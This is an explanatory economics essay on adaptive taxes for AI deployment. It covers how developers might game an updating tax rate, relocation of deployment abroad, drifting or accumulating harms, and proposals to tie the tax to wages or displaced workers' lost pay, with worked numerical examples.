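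Replacing the tax with tradable permits changes how firms manipulate the regulator. Moledina, Coggins and colleagues (2003), in *Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms*, consider a regulator that revises its policy after seeing how firms behaved, wrongly assuming that they are not strategic. Under a tax, firms cut pollution too much to get a lower rate. Under permits, they inflate the permit price so that the regulator will issue more permits. Taxes are better for society if the low-cost firm sets the permit price, and permits are better if the high-cost firm does.

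### The ratchet effect

In the cases so far, developers gain from restraint because the regulator rewards it with a lower rate. A regulator may instead demand more from a firm that has shown it can cut pollution cheaply, which gives the firm a reason to hide its low costs. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

In *The informational value of environmental taxes*, Ambec and Coria (2021) trace the idea to research from the 1980s. In a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a government buys from a supplier whose costs it doesn't know. If there is only one contract, the best one gets every type of supplier to reveal its costs. If a second contract will follow, some suppliers with different costs behave identically in the first, so the government can't tell them apart.

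Ambec and Coria apply this to a firm that pays a fixed pollution tax and must also meet a standard that the regulator revises. A firm with low costs would normally cut pollution by more than the standard requires, to save tax. But doing so reveals its low costs and leads to a stricter standard, so some low-cost firms do only what the standard requires.

An AI regulator could create both incentives at once. In the target example, the regulator would see the developer meet the target at a tax of only 10 dollars. If it knew that the sixtieth unit did 40 dollars of harm, it would probably tighten the target, even though 60 units was already the best quantity. A developer that foresaw this would be more reluctant to push the tax down.

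Field evidence shows that regulators act on what firms reveal. Since 1992, Sweden has taxed nitrogen oxides from large boilers, while regional authorities and courts set a separate emission limit for each boiler. Ambec and Coria examined 739 boilers from 1980 to 2012. Authorities had revised 60 percent of the limits on taxed boilers and 41 percent of those on untaxed ones. They were also more likely to revise a taxed boiler's limit if its emissions had been well below that limit. Taxed boilers faced stricter limits than untaxed ones at the first revision, but there was no clear difference across all revisions. Firms therefore have a reason to hide low costs, but the study doesn't show that any firm did so.

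More direct field evidence shows that effort falls once it stops counting. China's central government required cities to reach a minimum number of days with acceptable air each year and gave no reward for exceeding it. Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, used daily data from 2015 to 2019 and found that air quality worsened as soon as a city was certain to meet its target. The officials were also competing for promotion through economic growth, so the comparison with a taxed company is loose. Still, a regulator that measured AI deployment only on dates known in advance would invite similar behaviour.

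### Deployment that only moves

A developer can also reduce the quantity the regulator counts without reducing use. It can serve customers from another country or relabel a taxed service. Faivre and Cen expect companies to look for the jurisdictions with the lowest taxes and move computation abroad. Customers can also switch to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, and run it on their own machines.

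Polluters have done much the same. Two Chinese cities piloted penalties that grew with each day of a violation, one starting in 2007 and the other in 2010. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge* (Hu, Wang and Wu, 2024) finds that small firms cut production, large firms put more effort into reducing pollution, and firms with several plants shifted production to plants outside the pilot cities.

Suppose that a tax of 40 dollars reduces taxed AI deployment from 100 units to 60, but 20 of the 40 missing units have moved to where the tax doesn't apply. People then still use 80 units, and the last one does 53.3 dollars of harm. The regulator calculates the marginal external cost at 60 units, gets 40 dollars, and doesn't change the tax. It believes that the tax has removed 2,133 dollars of harm, but the tax has removed only 1,200. Society loses at least 333 dollars a round compared with the best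 quantity.

A regulator with a good harm signal would notice that too much harm remained, but raising the tax would push more units to places where it doesn't apply. If half of every reduction in taxed use were relocation, the regulator would need a tax of 80 dollars to bring total use down to 60 units, and 40 of those units would be untaxed.

Under an adaptive tax, each relabelled unit also lowers the rate on the rest. Suppose the developer can relabel a fifth of its deployment, spread evenly over more and less valuable uses. The update rule then settles at a rate of 34.8 dollars. The developer deploys 72 units, 20 of them untaxed, and the last unit does 48 dollars of harm.

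The effect of relocation depends on the type of harm. A fraudster can reach the same victims through a server abroad, and a ton of CO2 does the same damage wherever a power station emits it. Moving a data centre reduces local air pollution at the old site but exposes people near the new one.

### How few developers there are, and how customers respond to price

A developer has more influence over the rate when it has fewer rivals. Irwin and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, as the main developers of the most advanced models. If a regulator taxed all six at one rate, each could probably see its own effect on that rate.

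Many more companies host models than develop them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines companies that sold access to open-weight models in late 2025. Demand was concentrated on a few models and persisted from one version to the next, although many companies hosted them. Listed prices varied relatively little between hosts, while speed and reliability varied more. A customer trying to avoid a tax could therefore often find the same model at another host, but perhaps not with the same speed and reliability.

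Switching can be automatic. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. If several hosts offer the same model, OpenRouter can choose between them by price or speed. An untaxed host could then gain business without customers doing anything.

Overall use appears to respond only weakly to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Anthropic (2025) compared similar tasks that customers gave its models and estimated that a 10 percent lower cost would raise use by about 3 percent. It called this analysis preliminary.

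These figures are a poor guide to what a tax would do. They compare different models or tasks rather than the same one before and after a price change, and better models usually cost more. Taken literally, Anthropic's estimate implies that reducing use by 40 percent would require prices to rise almost sixfold, and the OpenRouter figure implies a rise of more than a thousandfold. Even customers who would keep using AI at a higher price might quickly switch to an untaxed supplier. *State of AI* finds that open models already attract the customers who care most about cost.

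If demand is this insensitive, the developer loses more on each unit it holds back. Suppose each dollar of tax removed only a third of a unit, with the best quantity still at 60 and the best tax still at 40. In the two-round example with a step size of 1, the developer would then hold back about 7 units instead of 26.

### What a regulator can do about it

A schedule like Kaplow and Shavell's, in which the total tax equals the total harm, removes the reward for holding back because today's quantity affects only today's bill. The developer therefore deploys 60 units in both rounds. Under the update rule, a very patient developer expects to pay (2/3)q on every unit in the long run, for a total of (2/3)q², which grows twice as fast as the harm.

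Having few developers may even make a tax schedule easier to use. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, studies firms that each have private information about their costs, which are related to the damage. With a small or moderate number of firms, a tax schedule based on total emissions leads to the same outcome as a planner who knew the firms' average information. With a very large number, the schedule would require each firm to know too much.

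The regulator needs a damage function to write the tax schedule, but it can revise that function as evidence arrives. If the regulator learned the whole function, the developer would gain little by holding deployment to 34 units, because the same function gives the harm at 60. The developer could still gain by concealing incidents, and the regulator might not be able to infer much about the harm at 60 units from measurements taken at 34.

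If a schedule isn't practical, the regulator can set a single rate based on the whole industry's deployment. With five equal developers acting independently in the two-round example, total deployment would be 55.8 units instead of 34.3. This protection fails if the developers coordinate, and students in groups of only four roughly halved the tax in Vossler and colleagues' experiment. A common rate also gives each developer less reason to make its own product safer, as in the earlier example of ten developers.

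Charging every developer for the industry's total instead made manipulation worse in the experiment. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, considers such a tax for cases where the regulator can't measure each firm's emissions. AI providers already count tokens to bill for them, so a regulator of AI would rarely need this kind of tax.

The regulator could also start from a high rate and commit to a rule that adjusts it slowly. This combination worked best among the students who paid for their own output. Ambec and Coria find that firms reveal more if the regulator can commit in advance to how it will use the information. But keeping that commitment could mean leaving a rate in place after learning that it is wrong, and a slow rule takes longer to respond when the external cost changes.

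None of these measures stops deployment from moving abroad. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens at the point of sale, in the country where customers use them. In the relocation example, the regulator would still count and tax any of the 20 units that a foreign server sold to domestic customers. The tax would miss customers who run an open-weight model themselves, because nobody sells them tokens. It also suits harm from misuse better than harm from pollution, because the power station may be thousands of miles from the customer.

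## When the external cost does not hold still

The proofs that the update rule finds the right rate assume that a given amount of deployment does the same harm in every round. Maheshwari and colleagues mention sudden shocks as one reason to adapt a tax, but in their model the social cost is a fixed function, and harm from one round does not carry over to the next. A new AI model, a new kind of attack or a better defence could change that function while the regulator is still learning it.

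### A cost that rises steadily

Suppose the marginal external cost is the same at every quantity but rises by g dollars each round. The regulator measures it with a random error with mean zero and variance s², and applies the usual rule with a constant step size β.

The tax then lags behind the true cost. Each update removes a fraction β of the lag, and each round the cost rises by another g dollars. The lag stops growing when the two are equal, so

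lag = g/β.

Measurement errors also make the tax fluctuate. Each update keeps a share 1 − β of the old error and adds β times the new one. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and in the long run the variance v of the tax satisfies v = (1 − β)²v + β²s². Solving for v gives

v = βs²/(2 − β).

The mean squared error of the tax is the square of the lag plus this variance. The table uses a drift of 2 dollars a round and measurement errors with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. In the running example, each dollar of error in the tax moves deployment by one unit, so society's average loss is half the mean squared error.

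| Step size | Lag | Variance from noise | Mean squared error | Society's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 405 | 203 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 54 | 62 | 31 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 104 | 52 |

The best constant step size is about 0.46, which gives a mean squared error of about 49, only slightly lower than the error at 0.5.

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) proves a bound of the same form for a much wider range of problems, in which someone tracks the lowest point of a moving cost curve using noisy measurements of its slope. In this bound, the error from the starting point dies out over time. The noise term grows with the step size, while the drift term is inversely proportional to the square of the step size, so no step size removes both. When the drift is slow compared with the noise and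 becomes eight times as fast, the best step size becomes about four times as large.

Shrinking steps guarantee convergence when the external cost is fixed, but they fail when it drifts. To hold the lag at 50 dollars, the regulator needs a step size of at least 0.04, because 0.04 × 50 equals the drift of 2 dollars. The convergence conditions require the step size to shrink toward zero, so the lag eventually exceeds 50 dollars and any other limit.

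With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the tax is the average of all past measurements. If the cost starts at 10 dollars and rises by 2 dollars a round, it reaches 90 dollars after 40 rounds, but the tax is only 49 dollars, even if every measurement is perfect. The developer deploys 51 units when 10 would be best, and society loses about 840 dollars in that round. A constant step size of 0.5 would have brought the tax to about 86 dollars.

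Cutler and colleagues recommend a compromise for slow drift. The regulator starts with large steps and shrinks them in stages, each time moving the step size halfway towards the best constant size. The steps never become so small that the tax stops following the cost.

The results also cover harm that reacts to the regulator's choices, such as when attackers change their methods because a tax has made one service more expensive. In that case, the method finds a tax rate that suits the behaviour that rate produces, but does not check whether a different rate would lead to less harmful behaviour.

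### What a moving target costs in the long run

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, calculate how much any decision maker must lose when the cost function keeps changing. They measure the loss against someone who knows the cost function in each round and makes the best choice for it. This standard is tougher than the one Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used, which was the best constant tax.

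The *variation budget*, V, limits how much costs can change over T rounds. Each round contributes the largest change in any choice's cost since the round before, and V is an upper limit on the sum of these changes. The table shows how fast regret grows under the best possible method, leaving out constants.

| Shape of the social cost | What the regulator sees | Regret if the cost is fixed | Regret if it moves |
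|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Its slope, with noise | √T | V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex | Its slope, with noise | log T | √(V × T) |
| Strongly convex | Its total, with noise | √T | V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

The running example is strongly convex. Once the developer has adjusted to the tax, the slope of the social cost is the marginal external cost minus the tax. A regulator that can measure the marginal external cost can therefore work out the slope, so the second row applies to it. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is of order 9 if the cost is fixed and of order 100 if V is 1. The third row applies to a regulator that can measure only total benefits and harms, and that regulator does worse.

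In the worst case, where the cost changes unpredictably, regret grows in proportion to T if V does, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero, whichever method the regulator uses. A regular drift is easier to handle. If the regulator knows the cost rises by 2 dollars a round, it can remove the lag by adding 2 dollars at every update. But if the cost then starts to fall by 2 dollars a round, the same correction leaves the tax too high, by twice the lag it would have had without the correction. Relying on a trend seems risky for AI, where a new model may raise the harm and a new defence may lower it.

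Even one change in the cost can leave the tax wrong for a long time if the steps have become small. Suppose the cost is 40 dollars for 100 rounds and then jumps to 60. A regulator that averages all its past measurements would raise the tax to only 50 dollars after another 100 rounds. With a constant step size of 0.5, it would be within a dollar of the right rate after five updates. Besbes and colleagues give a similar example in which the cost function changes only once, halfway through, and the total loss from shrinking steps grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

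One remedy is to restart the learning method at regular intervals and return to large steps each time. Frequent restarts keep the method up to date but leave it less time to average out the noise. Alternatively, the regulator can use a constant step size and choose a larger one when V is larger.

Both remedies require an estimate of V in advance. In one case, the regulator expects V to stay constant, but it actually grows as the fourth root of T. The guaranteed average loss per round still shrinks, but halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many if the regulator had estimated V correctly.

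### When each further unit does less harm

The marginal external cost can also change as deployment changes. In the running example it rises with every unit, but some harms level off. Once fraudsters have one good tool for cloning voices, a second may add little harm. Cui and colleagues, whose planner learns tolls from traffic, assume that the correct toll never falls as a road gets busier. That is reasonable for most roads, but the equivalent assumption about a tax on AI may be wrong.

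*Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, each person either uses a shared resource or pays for a more expensive alternative, and total use harms everyone. The planner knows the harm but not the demand, and charges each user the marginal harm at the current level of use.

In one example, the marginal harm is 1 until 12 percent of people use the resource, and much lower after that. Going without it would cost 6 percent of people 1.2 each and everybody else 0.8. There are three equilibria:

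- At 6 percent, the tax is 1. Only the people who would lose 1.2 are willing to pay it.
- At 100 percent, the tax is low and everyone pays it.
- At 12 percent, the tax is just falling past 0.8. This equilibrium is unstable, because a few more users lower the tax and attract others, while a few fewer raise it and drive others away.

If the marginal harm above 12 percent is 0.1, the total cost to society is 0.81 at the first equilibrium and 0.21 when everyone uses the resource. The tax equals the marginal harm in both cases.

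Babaioff and colleagues simulated 1,000 people. In each round, one person picked at random made the best choice given what the others were doing. Use settled at 6 percent when 5, 10 or 11.5 percent of people were users at the start, and it rose to 100 percent when 12.5 or 50 percent were.

They also prove that if the highest marginal harm is 100 times the lowest, a Pigouvian schedule can leave society with up to 100 times the lowest possible cost. A flat rate at the geometric mean of the two extremes, such as 10 dollars when marginal harm ranges from 1 to 100 dollars, limits this to 10 times, and no other schedule guarantees better. These are worst cases over every possible demand curve. A regulator that has learned the demand from developers' responses could do better, and the problem disappears if marginal harm always rises with use.

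An adaptive tax has the same problem, and a changing cost makes it worse. In the earlier example, the marginal external cost falls by 1.5 dollars with each unit until it reaches zero. If the harm of the first unit varies, the best choice is always to deploy either 100 units or none.

| Harm of the first unit | Net benefit of 100 units | Best quantity | Where the rule settles from 100 units | Where it settles from none |
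|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 967 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 130 | −633 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 160 | −3,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one example, the first unit initially does 110 dollars of harm, the developer deploys 100 units, and the harm slowly gets worse. Once the first unit's harm exceeds about 122 dollars, society would be better off with no deployment. But the hundredth unit still does no harm, so the regulator keeps the tax at zero. It starts to raise the rate only when the first unit's harm passes 150 dollars, by which time society is losing 2,500 dollars a round. Deployment then collapses to zero.

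The same thing happens in reverse. If nothing is deployed and the harm slowly falls, the tax keeps deployment at zero until the first unit does less than 100 dollars of harm. By then society is missing out on 1,667 dollars a round. In both directions the regulator measures the marginal external cost perfectly. Measuring more often would not help, because the regulator would still be measuring the harm of the wrong unit.

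Economists have known about this difficulty for decades. In *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter in the 1988 second edition of their book *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, Baumol and Oates (2012) argue that a sufficiently strong external harm creates several local optima. Taxes can move the economy among the available outcomes but cannot change which outcomes are available. They may also steer the economy away from the best one.

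A common reason the external cost changes is that victims can give up. *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (Murty, 2006) explains the argument, which goes back to a 1972 paper by Starrett. A firm harmed by pollution can always shut down, so its output never falls below zero, and once output reaches zero, more pollution does the firm no further harm. Similarly, a software project that accepts bug reports from the public might receive more false AI-written reports than it can handle. Once it closes its reporting page, another thousand false reports do it no further harm, although the public has lost a useful service.

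Murty also describes a 1972 result by Baumol and Bradford. Every efficient outcome is an equilibrium under some Pigouvian tax, but an equilibrium under a Pigouvian tax need not be efficient if the harm is strong enough. The slopes of total benefit and total harm can match at a quantity that is not even the best among those nearby. To check whether an equilibrium is efficient, the regulator has to compare total benefits and harms at very different quantities, which takes far more knowledge than the update rule requires.

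### Harm that builds up

A third complication is that some harms outlast the deployment that caused them. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, criminals can reuse stolen personal records for years, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

Suppose each unit of deployment adds one unit to a stock of such harm, and each unit of the stock does $4 of damage per round, starting the next round. A tenth of the stock disappears every round, and society values a dollar of damage next round at 95 cents today.

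A unit deployed today then does 4 dollars of damage next round, which counts as 3.80 today. In the following round, 90 percent of the unit is left and the damage is discounted once more, so it counts as 3.80 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 3.25. Each later round counts for 0.855 times the one before. The right tax is the sum of all these amounts:

tax = 3.80 / (1 − 0.855) = 26.2 dollars.

If the regulator charged only for the next round's damage, the tax would be 3.80 dollars and the developer in the running example would deploy 96.2 units instead of 73.8. Each round of deployment at that level would cost society about 251 dollars, counting later damage at its discounted value.

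The right tax depends heavily on how long the harm lasts. The tax would be 55 dollars if only 2 percent of the stock disappeared each round, and 76 dollars if none did. After one round, the regulator would have to tell whether 90 or 98 percent of the original harm remained, which would be very hard with noisy data.

Accumulation can also mislead a regulator that tries to measure the external cost from recorded damage. Suppose it divides each round's damage by the number of units deployed in that round. If deployment holds steady, this figure is 4 dollars after one round, passes the correct value of 26.2 after about ten, and levels off at 40. The regulator would think AI was becoming ten times as harmful, even though the harm per unit had not changed. It would charge too little at first, and too much later because the final figure includes old damage and leaves out discounting.

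Economists already count future damage when they estimate the cost of carbon dioxide. The 190 dollars per ton in Muller's estimate for data centres is a discounted total of later damage. Nobody has a comparable figure for stolen records or downloaded models, whose damage per unit may change over time. If better tools made each stolen record 5 percent more damaging every round, the right tax in the example would rise from 26.2 to 37.2 dollars. The regulator would need to forecast that increase at the time of the theft, because taxing the same unit again later would make the scheme an ex-post tax.

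### How fast AI is changing

Some measures of AI have changed greatly in about a year. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, all originally paid work done by professionals, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

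That is a sixteenfold increase in about a year, or roughly 25 percent a month. The index measures useful work, not harm, and there is no reason to expect harm to grow at the same rate. But if the marginal external cost grew by a constant fraction r between updates, a constant step size β would leave the tax at a constant β/(β + r) of the right level. If the cost grew by 25 percent a month and the step size were 0.5, the tax would be about 67 percent of the right level if the regulator updated it monthly, 34 percent if quarterly, and less than 4 percent if annually.

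Few existing schemes are fast enough for this. Even Singapore reviews its road charges only about every three months.

New models also arrive often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and TechSpot describes its successor, Fable 5.1, which followed about three months later. Fable 5.2 came in November. If each model does a different amount of harm per token, every release makes the regulator's earlier measurements partly out of date. A regulator that updated the tax monthly could do so about three times per model. With a step size of 0.5 and immediate, accurate measurements, three updates remove seven-eighths of the initial error. If the first data on harm take four months to arrive, the regulator sets every rate using data about an older model.

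Prices have moved in both directions. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, but about half as much as the preview version of Mythos, a more restricted model. Later that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. The strongest model may therefore become more expensive while the price of a given level of ability falls. For misuse, the price of a given level of ability probably matters more, since a fraudster only needs a model that is good enough to deceive people.

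An adaptive tax adjusts well when operating costs fall. Suppose the model's operating cost in the running example falls by 20 dollars per unit, so the private marginal benefit rises to 120 − q. The best quantity rises from 60 to 72 units, and the best tax from 40 to 48 dollars. At the old tax, the developer expands to 80 units, and the regulator measures a marginal external cost of 53.3 dollars. With a step size of 0.5, the tax rises to 46.7 dollars and then to 47.8. The regulator doesn't need to know that operating costs have fallen, because the harm it measures rises with deployment.

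### Attackers and defenders

In cybersecurity, it is unclear whether a more capable model raises or lowers the external cost. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps the software's owner repair them first.

Anthropic's access limits show that it expects the same ability to be dangerous with some customers and useful with others. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions in areas like cybersecurity, was available only to selected partners. TechSpot reports that Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to approved organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. These limits do not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

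The order in which people get access to a model may matter as much as the number of users. Suppose a new model can find 90 serious weaknesses in hospital software, and each one that criminals find first costs a hospital 1,000 dollars. If criminals and hospitals get the model on the same day and the criminals act faster, the damage is 90,000 dollars. If hospitals get it two months earlier and repair 80 of the weaknesses, the damage is 10,000 dollars, though the number of tokens could be the same in both cases.

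The external cost could rise sharply after a release and then fall as defenders catch up, until the next model finds weaknesses the last one missed. If a regulator fitted a trend to the first few months, it would expect the harm to keep rising. If it instead waited for the average to settle, the model would be nearly obsolete by the time the tax was most accurate.

### Which changes a regulator can follow

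Measuring more often reduces the error when the external cost changes gradually, as long as each measurement stays as accurate as before. In the example of steady drift, measuring twice as often cuts the drift between updates from 2 dollars to 1. With the best step size, the mean squared error falls from 49 to 29.

But if the regulator counts incidents, halving the measurement period halves the number of incidents in each measurement and doubles its variance. The mean squared error then falls only to about 45, and measuring ever more often would never bring it below about 41. To do much better, the regulator would have to collect more evidence in the same period, for example by getting reports from more hospitals and insurers. Updating the tax faster can also give a large developer more reason to hold back deployment to lower the rate.

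Frequent measurement does not make up for data that arrive late. If the data are L rounds old, the lag becomes g/β + gL. For example, if the cost rises by 2 dollars a month and the data on break-ins are six months old, the tax is 12 dollars further behind, whatever the step size and however often the regulator checks its figures. The regulator can reduce this part of the lag only by discovering harm sooner or by predicting it from earlier signs, such as safety tests on a new model.

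Sudden jumps are even harder to handle, because much of the loss comes before the first update. Suppose the marginal external cost is the same at every quantity and jumps from 20 to 80 dollars. In the first round the tax is 60 dollars too low and society loses 1,800 dollars. With a step size of 0.5, the losses in all later rounds add up to only 600 dollars. Shorter rounds would reduce the loss, but only if the regulator could measure the jump in that shorter time.

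If the jump is temporary, reacting to it can increase the loss. Suppose the cost returns to 20 dollars after one round. The regulator, having just raised the tax to 50 dollars, lowers it to 35, then 27.5, and so on. The 1,800 dollars are already lost, and the needlessly high tax adds another 600. The regulator would have done better to leave the tax unchanged, but it could not have known that the jump would last only one round.

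A jump of this kind may have happened with Claude Fable 5. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release, when someone reported a way around its safeguards. A tax updated monthly would not have changed in that time. It is unclear how much the harm had changed either. Thezvi thinks it was already obvious that experts could get around any model's safeguards, so the report may have changed what officials knew more than what attackers could do. A regulator that raised its tax in response would have had to work out within days which of these had changed, with almost no data on actual harm.

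## Tying the tax to wages or unemployment

Fraud and pollution plainly harm outsiders, so a regulator knows that the tax rate on them should be above zero. It may not know whether AI's effect on jobs calls for any tax, because AI could replace workers and push wages down, or make workers more productive and push wages up. Several recent proposals therefore tie an AI tax to labour market outcomes instead of to what developers deploy.

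### A tax that can turn into a subsidy

*AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026), by Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell, proposes tying an AI tax to wages or unemployment (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*). Choi and Connell point out that even the heads of the leading American AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace human labour or complement it. Most policies nevertheless assume one answer. For example, a ban on data centres assumes AI is bad for workers, while a generous tax write-off for AI hardware assumes it is good for them.

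Taxing AI that turns out to be beneficial can lose society much more than taxing harmful AI gains. Suppose the private marginal benefit is 100 − q, as before, and each unit either costs outsiders 20 dollars or benefits them by 20. Without a tax, the developer deploys 100 units. The best quantity is 80 if AI is harmful and 120 if it is beneficial, so society loses 200 dollars either way. A fixed tax of 20 dollars removes that loss if AI is harmful. If AI is beneficial, the tax holds deployment 40 units below the best quantity, and the loss rises to 800 dollars. This tax therefore does better on average than no tax only if the regulator is more than 75 percent sure that AI is harmful.

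Choi and Connell would tax automation when real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) fall, and subsidize it when they rise. They extend an existing macroeconomic model of automation to compare this adaptive rule with fixed policies in two worlds, one where AI on balance replaces human labour and one where it complements it. A tax designed for the first world causes large losses in the second, and vice versa. Of the policies they compare, only the adaptive rule improves welfare in both, though a fixed tax or subsidy of the right size for one world might do better there.

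They also argue that both sides of the AI debate should be willing to commit to the rule in advance, because each expects it to produce the result they want. People who want to slow AI down mostly expect wages to fall, which would trigger a tax, while people who want to speed it up expect a subsidy. The agreement might break down once the first wage figures come out, because the losing side would then have a reason to dispute them.

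A tax tied to wages can depend on how fast wages are currently falling, or it can keep rising until they stop falling, and the two rules lead to different tax rates. Suppose AI would lower real wages by 3 percent a year without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces that fall by 0.2 percentage points. If the first rule sets 5 points of tax for each percent of annual wage decline, the tax settles at 7.5 percent while wages keep falling by 1.5 percent a year. Under the second rule, the tax settles at 15 percent, where wages are stable.

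Neither figure depends on what AI is worth to its users or on the size of the external cost. The update rule of Maheshwari and colleagues stops adjusting the tax when it equals the marginal external cost, whereas a wage rule stops when wages meet a set condition, much as Baumol and Oates's tax stops changing when pollution reaches a target. Wages also don't measure many of AI's other harms. If wages rose during a wave of AI fraud, the rule would subsidize the fraudsters' tools unless the regulator added a separate tax for misuse.

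Choi and Connell would put the rule into practice in two steps. The first is to tax capital and labour equally. Suppose a worker would do a task for 50 dollars, payroll taxes add 4 dollars, and AI does the same task for 52. The firm chooses AI, although AI uses 2 dollars more of society's resources. Correcting this distortion doesn't require knowing whether AI will raise or lower wages.

The second step is a national sales tax on AI use. An independent labour-market body would tie the tax rate either to the unemployment that AI causes or to the change in real wages, and the rate could be negative. This rate would be harder for a developer to manipulate than one based on deployment, because holding back a few units would hardly move national wages. But negative rates would allow a new kind of abuse. If the government paid 10 percent of every AI sale, two related companies could sell each other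 tokens that nobody needs, at whatever price they liked, and collect the subsidy.

A fall in wages is not by itself an external cost, even if the body measures it perfectly, because employers and customers may gain what workers lose. It counts as one only if it is linked to a loss for society as a whole.

### Lost customers

In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the connection is that displaced workers spend less, so rival firms lose sales. In the full model, some tasks are harder to automate than others, so firms may automate only some of them.

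In the earlier example of five firms, a task costs 100 dollars in wages, and each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 30 dollars. Suppose AI now does a task for 40 dollars, which saves the firm 60 dollars before integration costs. The integration cost per task starts at zero and rises by a dollar with each percent of the workforce that the firm replaces. Each firm bears only 6 dollars of the lost sales per task, so it automates until the integration cost reaches 54 dollars, at 54 percent of its workforce. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each stopped at 30 percent, where the 60-dollar saving equals 30 dollars of integration cost plus the full 30 dollars of lost sales.

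Each firm gains an average of 1.62 dollars per task when all five automate 54 percent of their tasks, and would gain 4.50 dollars if all five automated 30 percent. Even if all five know this, each earns more by automating 54 percent than by automating less, whatever the other four do. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would automate 30 percent of its tasks, two firms 45 percent each, and a very large number of firms almost 60 percent each.

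Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare a tax on automation with five other remedies. In the example, four of those remedies and the tax work out as follows:

| Policy | Share of tasks automated | Share that maximizes joint profit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 54% | 30% | People have more to spend, but automating a task saves the firm just as much |
| Tax on profits | 54% | 30% | The tax takes the same share of profit at every level of automation |
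| Retraining that lets displaced workers recover 60% of their pay, up from 40% | 56% | 40% | Each automated task now costs the industry 20 dollars of sales |
| Voluntary agreement to stop at 30% | 54% | 30% | Each firm gains 2.88 dollars a task by breaking the agreement |
| Tax of 24 dollars per automated task | 30% | 30% | Each firm now pays for the sales its rivals lose |

The fifth remedy, giving workers shares in the firms, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The claim that only a tax works applies to these six policies. A legal limit of 30 percent would have the same effect in this model.

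The firms would pay an average of 7.20 dollars a task in tax, more than the 4.50 they gain from automation. The tax would therefore leave them worse off unless the government gave the money back or spent it in a way that restored their sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending it on retraining, which raises displaced workers' later incomes and so lowers the tax that the industry needs.

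The result depends on who buys the industry's products. In the basic model, wages are fixed and the firms' owners buy nothing from the industry. If the owners spent half of their extra income there, as workers do, the 60 dollars saved on the first task would bring back all 30 dollars of lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains if owners do some spending there, wages are flexible, or new firms enter. But the size of the tax depends on how much owners spend, and nobody has measured that for AI.

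If this model is right, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover is a better index for the tax than the average wage or the national unemployment rate. In the example, the right tax is 24 dollars if they recover 40 percent, 16 dollars if they recover 60 percent, and zero if they recover everything. An independent body would therefore need to track the later earnings of people who had lost their jobs to AI.

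### When manual work pays better than office work

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also derives a tax that can change sign, but its argument does not involve external costs. The model has two types of worker, cognitive and manual. The government wants to move income from the better-paid type to the other, but it can observe only what people earn, not which type they are. If the support is too generous, better-paid workers will work less to qualify for it.

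Suppose a cognitive worker earns 40 dollars an hour, while a manual worker earns 20 and makes 800 dollars in a 40-hour week. The cognitive worker could make 800 dollars in 20 hours and collect the support meant for manual workers. If AI lowers the cognitive worker's hourly wage to 32 dollars and raises the manual worker's to 24, the manual worker makes 960 dollars a week, and the cognitive worker needs 30 hours to match that. Working less to claim support is now less attractive, so the government can give manual workers more support. Firms ignore this benefit when they decide how much AI to use, so the government should subsidize AI.

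The argument reverses if AI later lowers cognitive wages to 20 dollars an hour while manual workers earn 25. The government now supports cognitive workers, who make 800 dollars a week, and a manual worker could earn that in 32 hours. More AI would reduce those hours further, so the government should tax AI and subsidize manual work and traditional machinery. Growiec and colleagues describe the threshold as the point where cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, although nobody in the model can change type. A universal basic income does not change the result.

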